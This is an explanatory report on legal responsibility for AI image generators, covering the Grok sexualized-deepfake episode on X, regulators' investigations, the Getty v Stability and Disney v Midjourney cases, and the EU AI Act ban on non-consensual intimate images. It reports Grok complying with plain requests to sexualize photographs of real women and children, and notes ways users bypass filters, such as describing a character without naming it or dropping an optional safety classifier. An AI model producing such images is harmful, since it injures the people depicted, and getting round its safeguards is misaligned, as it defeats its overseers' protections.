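xAI and X could change Grok for every user at once. By 13 or 14 January, the share of Grok's pictures on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics, from about half at the end of December. Those measurements come from the eve or the day of X's announcement of technical restrictions. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the paywall or from changes that X had not announced.

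No developer of a downloadable model could have achieved this in two weeks. But the same central control had also made the editing feature available to every X user in December, and the safeguards were added only after the pictures had been made. Users had no reliable way to know the rules, because what Grok would draw depended on the date, whether they used X or the app, and perhaps their country.

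Stopping new pictures also did not remove the old ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, people could open its picture through a direct link. X controlled both the posts and the files, so it could delete them far more easily than a victim could remove copies scattered across the internet.

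The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* lists the demands of a coalition of American attorneys general. One is to let all X users control whether Grok can edit their content, another measure that only such a company could provide. This would have given the teenagers in Bouchaud's examples some protection before anyone made a request. It would remove the one-click way to edit someone's photograph, though a person could still save the photograph and upload it again.

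Failures continued after January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described sexualized pictures and videos of celebrities that remained available through Grok. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that Grok was still generating banned content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualized pictures even after users said that the people shown had not consented. The article does not date those tests.

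These reports show that the safeguards could still fail, but they do not give a failure rate. In the tests that IBTimes UK describes, Gemini also made a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand, though it rejected another request. The consent test is particularly damaging for Grok because the user had supplied the information about consent, which a filter usually cannot determine on its own.

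### How X and xAI assign the blame

X first responded in early January, when its safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). When X announced the restrictions later that month, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. xAI's press office sent the automated message "Legacy Media Lies" in reply to AFP's questions about CCDH's findings.

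In November 2026, after two American states sued, X issued a longer statement. It said that the people who tried to make sexual images of minors had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent" its safeguards. X added that it had acted promptly, that its protections are designed to block explicit images of minors or real people, and that offenders should face prosecution. In July, xAI had sued a user it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok.

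Users who ask for such pictures are responsible for their conduct. Punishing them may also deter others, and a service with account records is well placed to help. But X's description of users as determined attackers does not fit the pictures that Bouchaud collected in December and early January. In those cases, users asked for sexualized edits in plain words, and Grok complied. X's description may fit some people who used the app later, after the safeguards became stricter.

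Blaming users also leaves open whether the company used its ability to monitor its own service. Michigan Public (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that a man in Wyoming used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit items, and that the company failed to report suspected abuse adequately. If the allegation is true, a company that logs requests could have noticed this pattern, while the developer of a model that runs on users' own computers could not.

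xAI does send reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material. But according to Harrison Dupré, NCMEC has said that the reports almost always lack key information, which makes more than 90% of them useless. A log of users' requests does little to protect children if the authorities do not receive enough of it to identify an offender.

### Ofcom's investigation and its limits

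Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, taken appropriate steps to keep people in Britain from seeing it, and removed it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

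On 17 February, Ofcom announced that it would conduct a behavioural audit of X and Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices it managed, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026).

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X corrected it at once. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to focus on illegal content, including non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It set aside the duties specific to children's access to harmful content without making a finding on them.

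The investigation was still open in early December, almost eleven months after it started. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision, in which it would set out any suspected breach for X to respond to. It had promised another update before the end of the year.

A decision against X would address only part of the problem. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers pictures that users share with each other, but generally not those that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. Ofcom could therefore investigate the spread of Grok's pictures on X, but not the creation of illegal pictures in the standalone Grok service. It was still considering whether that service had broken the separate rules on age checks for pornography. Since 6 February, it has also been an offence for anyone in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without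 their consent.

### Data protection, the European Commission and the American states

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, can examine matters that Ofcom cannot. On 3 February, it began investigating whether X and xAI handled personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently in developing and running Grok, and whether they had safeguards against harmful edited pictures. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data whether Grok posts the edited version on X or shows it only to the person who requested it. It is unclear how far the investigation has progressed.

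The European Commission told X in January to keep relevant documents until the end of 2026 and opened its own investigation on 26 January. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle reports that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok in its reports because it is either part of X or a related system.

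This argument is persuasive for the Grok account on X, which posted its pictures in users' conversations. It is harder to apply to the separate app and website, which people can use without visiting X. The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle called the case a test of whether Europe enforces its existing laws. By then, the episode had helped bring about a new European ban on AI systems for making intimate images without consent.

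In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating xAI in mid-January. On 16 January, he wrote to the company demanding that it stop creating and distributing non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to Recording Law's *Teens Sue xAI Over Grok's Sexually Explicit Deepfake Images*. A state law in force since 1 January lets prosecutors seek up to $250,000 per violation from companies that recklessly help distribute such deepfakes. It is unclear whether California has taken further formal action.

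Canada and Japan also investigated Grok, and victims sued. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports on one proposed class action, filed in California in January.

Oregon and Virginia went further than California in November 2026 and sued SpaceX, which had merged with xAI earlier in the year. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports their claim that Grok's design led to the spread of abusive images. The states also allege that the company misled consumers about safety and deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. The courts have yet to rule. If the states can prove their claims, X will find it much harder to blame the pictures on users who defeated its protections.

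## Getty Images v Stability AI and Disney v Midjourney: who answers for copied works

The lawsuits over Grok concern harm to the people in the pictures. Photographers, picture agencies and film studios have also sued image companies, alleging that the companies copied their work. Getty Images v Stability AI and Disney v Midjourney are useful to compare because Stability AI publishes the weights of its models, while Midjourney keeps its weights on its own servers.

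Such cases raise two legal questions. One is whether a company infringes copyright by training a model on other people's pictures or distributing the trained model. The other is who is responsible when a generated picture reproduces something protected, such as a photograph, a film character or a trade mark. Copyright lets an owner control the copying of a work. A trade mark is a sign, such as a name or logo, that identifies the business a product comes from.

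### The claims Getty dropped

Getty Images licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other customers. Pictures on its websites carry a grey watermark band with the name Getty Images or iStock, and only customers who pay for a licence get a copy without it. Getty accused Stability AI of using millions of its pictures without permission to train Stable Diffusion. Stability admitted that it had used at least some of them, and that one of the LAION lists included about 12.3 million items from Getty.

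Getty lost most of its case against Stability AI on 4 November 2025, when Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in the High Court of England and Wales (*Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, 2025). By then, Getty had dropped its most important claims. It had no evidence that anyone had trained Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom, so it could not challenge the training under British copyright law.

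Getty also gave up its claim that some generated images copied its photographs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) calls this blocking "negative matching". Getty's database rights claim depended on the other two claims and ended with them.

The judge therefore never decided whether training a model on Getty's pictures was legal. In a second High Court of England and Wales ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she dismissed the dropped claims, but had the order record that Getty had abandoned them during closing submissions so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty's separate case in the United States continued.

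### Why the weights are not an infringing copy

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the downloadable model. Under British law, a business commits secondary infringement if it imports or distributes an "infringing copy" of a work and knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Slaughter and May, another law firm, describes the rule as aimed at "downstream dealings" with infringing goods, such as a shop importing pirated DVDs.

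Getty argued that the same rule covered Stable Diffusion. Training the model had involved copying photographs, so making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, and people in Britain had since downloaded it. Getty accepted that the weights did not contain its photographs, but said the law did not require them to.

The judge agreed that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded file can count as one. But she held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work at some point. She relied on *Sony v Ball*, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the short time it held copied data. Training had altered Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never stored any of the photographs.

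By this reasoning, someone who photocopies 100 cookbooks without permission and then writes a new one may have broken the law by making the photocopies, but the new cookbook is not an infringing copy unless it reproduces parts of the old ones.

The ruling depends on the finding that the model stored no copies. The technical experts in the case agreed that a network can memorize some training pictures, mainly those repeated many times in training. They cited a study that found memorization of pictures with between 200 and 3,000 duplicates. A court might decide differently if an owner could show that a particular photograph was recoverable from the weights. Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) contrasts the London judgment with one from a Munich court a week later, which went against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorized.

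The judge also set out what would follow if she was wrong about the law. Downloading the model in Britain would count as importing it, and there may have been millions of such downloads. Stability had distributed later versions of the model through Hugging Face. It also knew, or had reason to believe, that the training data included watermarked Getty pictures used without the owners' consent.

DreamStudio, Stability's paid service, would still have been safe from this claim because it ran on servers outside Britain and never sent customers a copy of the model. In this respect, Stability took on a legal risk by publishing the weights that it could have avoided by only running a service.

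### Who put the watermark there?

Getty had more success with its trade mark claims. Some of Stable Diffusion's pictures contained a version of the Getty Images or iStock watermark, often distorted, because the model had learned from many pictures that carried one. The watermark could appear even when the prompt did not mention it, as with "photo of two girls hugging".

Stability argued that users control the model and are responsible for its output, as Stability's terms told them. A company infringes a trade mark only if the company itself uses the sign, which requires active behaviour and some control over that use. Stability wanted the court to treat it similarly to Google and Amazon in earlier European cases. Judges had ruled that Google did not use brand names merely by letting advertisers buy them as search keywords, and that Amazon did not use a perfume's brand merely by storing bottles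 for a seller.

Hany Farid, one of the technical experts, explained that the comparison with an ordinary tool fails because the user of an image generator controls the request, but not the developer's choice of training data and filters. In Photoshop, by contrast, the user places every pixel. Stability's barrister had told the court that the user was completely in control, but accepted under questioning that this was an overstatement.

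The judge held Stability responsible for the watermarks because it had chosen the training data for later versions of its model and could have filtered out watermarked pictures. Since nobody wants someone else's watermark on their picture, she found it hard to see how users had any control over whether one appeared. Terms that made users solely responsible did not change her conclusion.

The judge's reasoning also covered downloaded models, because someone who ran an unmodified copy at home had not chosen the watermark either. She accepted that Stability had less control over copies that users could modify than over its own services, where it scanned prompts for celebrities' names and checked finished pictures.

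Who had released each version mattered more. Stability had supplied computing power for version 1 and linked to it from its website, but CompVis, the university research group, had published the weights on its own pages. The judge held that Stability was not directly liable for downloads from those pages. Getty had ruled out arguing that the two were jointly liable.

| Version and route | Did Stability release it? | Result for the watermarks |
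|---|---|---|
| Version 1, downloaded from CompVis's pages | No | Stability not directly liable |
| Version 1, on Stability's own services | Yes | Infringed iStock trade marks |
| Version 2 | Yes | Infringed Getty Images trade marks |
| XL and version 1.6 | Yes | No evidence that any British user had produced a watermark |

The judge called these findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". The iStock finding was based on two pictures, and the Getty Images finding on a single picture of a Japanese temple garden. She could not tell how often users had produced similar pictures. She also dismissed the claim that the watermarks had harmed or exploited the reputation of Getty's trade marks, and refused to award additional damages.

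Tobitt reports that Getty nevertheless welcomed the ruling as confirmation that the model's provider, not the user, is responsible. That reading is too broad for most pictures. The judge distinguished watermarks, which can appear without the user asking for them, from pornography or violent images that a user deliberately requests. Someone who types "Darth Vader" is asking for that character, so a developer has a better argument that the user shares responsibility or bears it alone.

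### The appeal

In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She considered it a new question on which reasonable lawyers could disagree, and one that could affect other software. She refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks, which left it to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Fairhurst, 2026, *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*).

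The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in late 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. It is unclear when the court will rule. If Getty wins, a company that trains a model abroad on unlicensed pictures could infringe copyright by offering the weights to people in Britain. The appeal cannot settle whether the training itself would be legal in Britain, since Getty dropped that claim.

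Stability had retired all the relevant versions by December 2025, though copies remained on people's own computers.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California in June 2025. They complained that its models could generate characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit that September, and the court has since combined the cases. The studios allege that Midjourney infringed their copyright by copying their films and programmes for training, and by making and displaying pictures of their characters.

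Midjourney already blocks some violence and nudity, and Disney and Universal argue in their complaint that it could use similar technology to block their characters. They also point out that other AI services have measures against copying. One such measure was the prompt rewriting in Microsoft's version of DALL·E 3. Warner Bros. alleges that Midjourney had stopped subscribers from making videos of some protected characters, then removed the restriction.

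If the studios can prove these claims, Midjourney will find it hard to argue that it could do nothing. But a filter for characters is harder to design than one for nudity. A filter can easily block the name Darth Vader, but users can still describe a tall villain with a black helmet and cape. It could also compare each finished picture with known images of the character, but a match would not show whether the user was a Disney employee, a critic making a parody or someone selling unlicensed T-shirts.

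Midjourney has made a related argument that people can have legitimate reasons to depict famous characters, including criticism and non-commercial fan art. A filter would therefore block some lawful pictures, but that doesn't mean Midjourney couldn't build one. Its nudity filter also blocks some lawful pictures, and Midjourney uses it even though it restricts artists.

The case for holding Midjourney responsible is stronger when a character appears without a specific request. Warner Bros. says a prompt for a "classic comic book superhero battle" produced Warner Bros. characters. The user asked for superheroes without necessarily wanting Superman, much as Stable Diffusion users had asked for photographs without requesting a watermark. However, the English judgment does not bind American courts, and it applied trade mark law, while the studios rely on copyright.

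Midjourney's main defence for its training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. Midjourney wants to use the studios' own AI projects as evidence on some of these points. It argues that if studios trained models on unlicensed work to plan films, this would show a custom across the industry (Сизов, *Midjourney*, 2026).

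A magistrate judge ordered the studios to disclose some information about their use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The order covered only AI used to make pictures and videos for consumers. Moon (2026) reports in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court* that Midjourney went back to the court in July 2026 to seek more disclosure. It also wanted every prompt the studios had entered into Midjourney and the resulting pictures, including those the studios did not consider infringing.

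David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer, called Midjourney's search for documents a fishing expedition. He said the studios wanted to stop Midjourney copying their films and programmes, not to close the company. Evidence that the studios train AI in the same way could weaken their claim that such training harms the market. But it would not give Midjourney permission to use their work, and a common practice can still be illegal.

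Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case. Under American law, a company can be directly liable for its own copying or secondarily liable for its part in someone else's copying. In March 2026, the Supreme Court limited secondary liability for internet service providers, a ruling that Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) counts among the most important of the year's first half. Midjourney relies on that ruling. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement.

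An internet provider carries files that already exist, whereas Midjourney's model makes a new picture on Midjourney's own computers. This difference weakens the comparison between the two. It also supports the studios' claim of direct copying, which would remain even if Midjourney defeated the claim of secondary liability.

PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports the latest known step. On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved a procedure, agreed by both sides, that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train V4 to V8 into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. Only those lawyers can access the copy, whereas LAION's list is public. The order did not decide fair use or infringement.

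### Licensed data and a promise to pay

Adobe has tried to avoid such disputes with Firefly, its family of image models. It trained the first Firefly model on licensed pictures from its Adobe Stock library, openly licensed work, and material whose copyright had expired. Getty also used its own licensed library to train the generator it developed with NVIDIA and launched in 2023.

Licensed training data removes the main argument that the developer copied pictures without permission, but it offers less protection against legal problems with the outputs. Adobe acknowledged in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training pictures were AI-generated, because contributors had uploaded such pictures to Adobe Stock. A contributor can license their own rights in a picture, but not a film studio's rights in a character that appears in it.

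Adobe therefore also offers some customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them and cover certain costs if an outsider claims that a Firefly picture infringes its rights. Adobe introduced this in 2023 for businesses using selected Firefly features. The conditions matter as much as the promise:

- The customer needs a business agreement that includes the indemnity. An ordinary subscription does not provide it automatically.
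- The picture has to come from a feature that Adobe covers, which excludes features still in beta testing.
- When Adobe added other companies' models to the Firefly app in 2025, the indemnity did not extend to their pictures.
- The promise does not cover problems that customers cause themselves, for example by uploading somebody else's photograph or altering the finished picture.

Suppose an advertising agency uses a Firefly feature covered by the indemnity to make a picture of a fox, and an illustrator claims that it copies her work. Adobe would have to defend the agency under the agreement. If the agency had uploaded the illustrator's picture and asked for a similar one, the agency would probably have to pay for its own defence. The indemnity determines who pays the legal costs, but not whether the agency may keep using the picture.

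Midjourney's terms, by contrast, may require a customer whose use leads to a lawsuit to cover Midjourney's costs. Open-model licences usually offer users no protection. The Stable Diffusion licence disclaims any warranty that the model does not infringe other people's rights, and Apache 2.0, which covers the smallest FLUX.2 models, has a similar disclaimer. A design studio that runs either model on its own computers has no supplier to pay its legal costs if an illustrator sues.

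Both licences allow someone who redistributes the model to offer a warranty or indemnity at their own expense. A hosting company could therefore run an open model and sell its customers the same protection that Adobe offers, though the risk would be greater if it did not know what the developer had used for training. An indemnity depends on a company having enough money and confidence to give one, whether or not the weights are secret.

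A disclaimer may stop the design studio from recovering its losses from the developer, but an illustrator or Getty can still sue the developer. Stability's terms did not protect it from the trade mark claim.

### Does running a service increase the risk?

There is good evidence that running an image service gives a company more power to prevent copying. Stability could block the prompts in Getty's examples on its own services, but someone with a downloaded copy of the model could still use them. The evidence is more mixed on whether running a service also exposes a company to more legal claims, because the effect of hosting depends on what the rights owner is complaining about.

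| Complaint | Effect of running a service instead of publishing weights | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company copied pictures for training | Little, since the training comes first | Undecided in both cases |
| The weights are an infringing copy | Lowers the risk in Britain if the servers are abroad | Rejected, but under appeal |
| An unwanted trade mark appears in a picture | Little, if the company released the model itself | Decided against Stability on a few examples |
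| A picture shows a character the user asked for | Probably raises the risk | Alleged against Midjourney, not decided |

Developers of open models also face legal claims over training, and giving a model away would not excuse a developer that had illegally copied pictures to train it. The photography company Evox has sued Stability AI, Runway and the art site DeviantArt, alleging that they used at least 100,000 of its car pictures without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

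There are signs that running a service does increase legal exposure for finished pictures. An adviser to the European Union's top court has suggested that copyright-infringing answers from Gemini could make Google liable, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court and concerns news articles, but its reasoning could also matter to image services, which likewise produce the disputed material on their own computers.

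In the Getty case, the judge considered the developer's earlier choices about training data as well as its control at the moment of generation. At least for trade marks, this limits how far companies can reduce their risk by publishing weights and leaving users to run them. The judge did not decide how far this applies once someone else has modified the model. For example, a hobbyist who trains a LoRA on pictures of Darth Vader chooses those pictures, which the developer of the base model may never have seen.

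Copyright owners also have practical reasons to sue a company that runs a service. Midjourney has a known address, records of its users' requests and income from subscriptions. Someone who makes pictures of Darth Vader on a home computer may infringe too, but is harder to find and might have little money to pay damages.

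## The European Union's ban on AI-made intimate images: duties that depend on control

Judges in the copyright cases have had to apply laws that predate image generators, but the European Union has written a new rule for intimate images. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards, and what counts as adequate depends partly on how much control its provider keeps over it.

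### What the two prohibitions cover

Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices that the EU considers too harmful, such as social scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities. Nobody may place such a system on the market, put it into service or use it without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

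The other prohibition concerns child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. The definition includes realistic images of children who do not exist, and consent is irrelevant. National law can still permit some activities, such as police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

The prohibition on intimate images is narrower than its popular name, the "nudifier ban", may suggest.

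| Picture | Does the ban on intimate images cover it? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude of a colleague, made from her holiday photograph | Yes, unless she explicitly consented |
| The same colleague in swimwear that hides her intimate parts | No |
| A cartoon nude of a politician | No |
| A realistic nude of an invented adult | No |
| An existing intimate photograph with a new background | No |
| An existing intimate photograph, altered to expose more | Yes, unless the person explicitly consented |

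The Grok episode prompted the ban, but many of the pictures Grok posted on X would fall outside it, even humiliating ones, because they showed women in swimwear or underwear. The ban would cover the nudity that AI Forensics found in Grok's separate app if the pictures showed identifiable people who had not consented. In either case, victims can still use national laws on privacy and the right to one's image.

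A company that breaks either prohibition faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, while a small undressing site with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000. An order to leave the market would probably hurt such a site more than the fine.

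### How the ban came about

In early February 2026, *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that a growing group of countries, including Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia, wanted a ban. They hoped to add it to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments already under negotiation. The package was mainly meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties, so it was uncertain whether lawmakers could legally use it for a new prohibition.

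Governments disagreed about this route, as the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows. Ireland supported it but asked for careful drafting. Belgium shared the aim but did not want it to delay the package, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws. Finland opposed adding prohibitions because companies needed to know their duties well before August.

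Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, which gave companies a little over four months to prepare.

### Recital 12, step by step

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the lawmakers explain their reasons. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. In recital 12 of the amending regulation, the lawmakers explain who the two prohibitions should apply to.

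They first confirm that companies may continue developing the technical ability to generate and edit images. They then address providers and deployers separately. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system for something other than personal, non-professional activity.

A provider can break the ban in two ways. Let I mean that the system is intended to make the forbidden material, F that such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, and S that the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Supplying the system is illegal if:

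I or (F and not S)

A website that advertises undressing people in photographs without their consent meets condition I, so filtering a few words would not make it legal. A business can still make intimate pictures of consenting adults, but under recital 12 it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

Authorities can look at a system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and the functions it offers users to decide whether it meets F. The outcome must also be possible "without requiring significant technical modification". A single strange result from an innocent prompt would probably not count as reproducible, but the output of an editing tool that undresses people whenever a user asks would.

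For S, the lawmakers list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. A provider doesn't have to use them all. Its measures should suit the system, match the state of the art, and demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They should also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them, unless those attempts involve significant technical modification.

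A provider that keeps "effective control" of its system, for instance by running it through a website, may also need ways to follow up and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. If a provider observes or receives reports that people are bypassing its safeguards, it must take corrective measures. These need only be reasonable for the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)".

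That allowance concerns corrections after release, so it does not excuse a developer from taking precautions beforehand. A developer that cannot change downloaded copies arguably has more reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing it, although the recital does not include this point.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency can legally use a poorly protected generator for pictures of shoes, even if the provider broke the law by supplying it. A deployer who gets an intimate picture by accident does not break the ban either.

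### Models, systems and exemptions

Both prohibitions apply to AI systems, and a file of model weights may not count as one. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions*, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Elsewhere, the Act describes a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

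ChatGPT is clearly a system, and so is a program that loads FLUX and gives the user a prompt box. A bare weights file is probably only a model, though no court has yet ruled on the distinction. But developers often publish weights together with code that runs them, and recital 12's mention of open-source releases suggests that lawmakers expected the ban to reach some of these packages.

The Act exempts open-source developers from many of its rules, but the exemption does not cover prohibited systems, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide. Some open-weight models would not qualify for it anyway. Under *Recital 102*, a licence counts as free and open-source if it lets users run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the model. The Apache licence of the smallest FLUX.2 models allows all of this, but the non-commercial licence of FLUX.2 [dev] probably does not.

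People who use an AI system only for personal, non-professional activity are not deployers under the Act. This exemption matters more for intimate images than for most other subjects, because many of the people who make them do so privately.

### The test applied to five parties

ChatGPT is an example of a curated service whose operator is also the provider and keeps effective control. OpenAI does not intend it for intimate images of real people, so whether ChatGPT is legal under the ban depends on its safeguards. An authority can expect a lot from such a company because it can use almost every measure in recital 12 and correct a fault for all users at once. If the ban had applied in January 2026, xAI would have found it hard to defend the nudity in Grok's app, because the company was already refusing milder requests on X.

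It is unclear how many failures the law tolerates, and OpenAI's own tests show that a few harmful pictures get through its filters. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden material, whereas recital 12 accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood, and neither gives a figure.

For the developer of an open-weight model, much depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Running Stable Diffusion without its optional safety classifier hardly modifies the model, so providing a separate filter probably counts little towards the developer's compliance. Filtering the training data and training the model against such requests should count for more, since their effects remain in the downloaded model.

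Adding a LoRA is harder to classify, because it takes little effort but changes how the model behaves. If it counts as a significant modification, developers are mainly responsible for the model as they released it; otherwise, they have to consider the add-ons that other people are likely to publish. Black Forest Labs can point to extensive precautions for FLUX.2, but an authority would probably want to see absolute failure rates, which the company has not published.

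Nobody can add a safeguard to all older models, such as the re-uploaded copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It is also uncertain whether someone who merely re-uploads an old model becomes its provider.

Someone who makes a LoRA supplies only part of a model. If they make it to produce nudes of a particular woman without her consent, their intention is obvious, but an authority would first have to treat the add-on, or its combination with a base model, as an AI system. Under the Act, placing a system on the market also requires a commercial activity, even if the system itself is free. A creator who sells LoRAs would probably meet this condition, while a hobbyist who gives one away might not. An ordinary portrait LoRA of the same woman is an even harder case because its creator may not intend explicit use but can easily foresee it.

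Creating a Hugging Face Space, which combines a model with an interface, and offering it to the public looks much like supplying a system. Judging by the July 2026 audit, some editing Spaces could fail the test, unless it does not apply to their creators because they are hobbyists.

Hugging Face's position is less clear, because it runs the computers but did not write the apps. Recital 12's passage on effective control applies to providers. If Hugging Face is only a host, its main duties come from the Digital Services Act, which requires it to act once it knows about illegal content. A court or authority might instead decide that running and promoting a Space makes the company jointly responsible for it.

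The ban does not cover a private user who makes an intimate picture of a neighbour at home. It can affect such a user only by reducing the supply of suitable tools, so punishing the user is left to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize making such pictures and then sharing them publicly, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive does not require them to criminalize making pictures that are kept private, but individual countries can do so.

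### Objections to the ban

In Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority calls the measure "not a strict prohibition" because it depends on a system's purpose and use, not the technology. Words such as "reasonable" and "adequate" let authorities adapt to new methods, but a small developer cannot know in advance whether its safeguards will be enough. Authorities in 27 countries may also judge similar systems differently.

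A fixed failure rate would be clearer, but it would soon be out of date. The same rate also protects people less when nobody limits the number of attempts, as with a downloaded model. A flexible standard can account for this, as long as authorities explain how they apply it.

Official guidance has so far clarified little. The European Commission's general guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025, before the new bans, and *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) describes them as non-binding. *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a Commission memo that repeats the phrase "adequate technical safeguards". Developers of open models would benefit most from worked examples covering weights files and LoRAs.

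Even some supporters of the ban worried about its effect on open-source developers. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, argued in April that nobody can guarantee that users will never defeat a safeguard. It called for the law to exempt providers with adequate protections. If another company removed those protections and built its own app, the brief argued, that company should be liable, not the original model's developer.

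The final text largely follows this approach, since a provider with adequate safeguards passes the test. But no explicit rule transfers liability to whoever removes the safeguards, so a developer has to rely on the undefined phrase about significant modification. AlgorithmWatch's proposal is fair to a developer whose safeguards take real effort to undo, but it would be too generous to one that supplied only an optional filter, unless authorities judged that filter inadequate from the start.

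European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and eight other organizations including AlgorithmWatch objected that lawmakers had rushed the ban through without proper consultation. Their joint position, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), points out that the AI Act already has a yearly procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. The groups also thought the ban made a package that weakened other protections look better than it was, and they urged the Parliament to reject the whole package.

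Supporters could reply that millions of people had just seen how quickly such pictures can spread, and that waiting for the ordinary procedure would have left victims unprotected for longer. This is a good reason for speed, but a fuller consultation might have settled questions about hobbyists, add-ons and hosting sites that authorities now have to resolve case by case.

EDRi also feared that broad terms would lead companies to block lawful material, including consensual adult content and information about sexual health. Lawmakers reduced this risk by limiting the ban to realistic images of identifiable people and excluding medical uses and virtual clothes fitting. But a general image service usually cannot tell whether the person in a photograph has consented. The ban exposes the service to a large fine for allowing a forbidden picture but not for refusing a lawful one, so it has good reason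 to refuse all nude pictures of real people.

### The first days of enforcement

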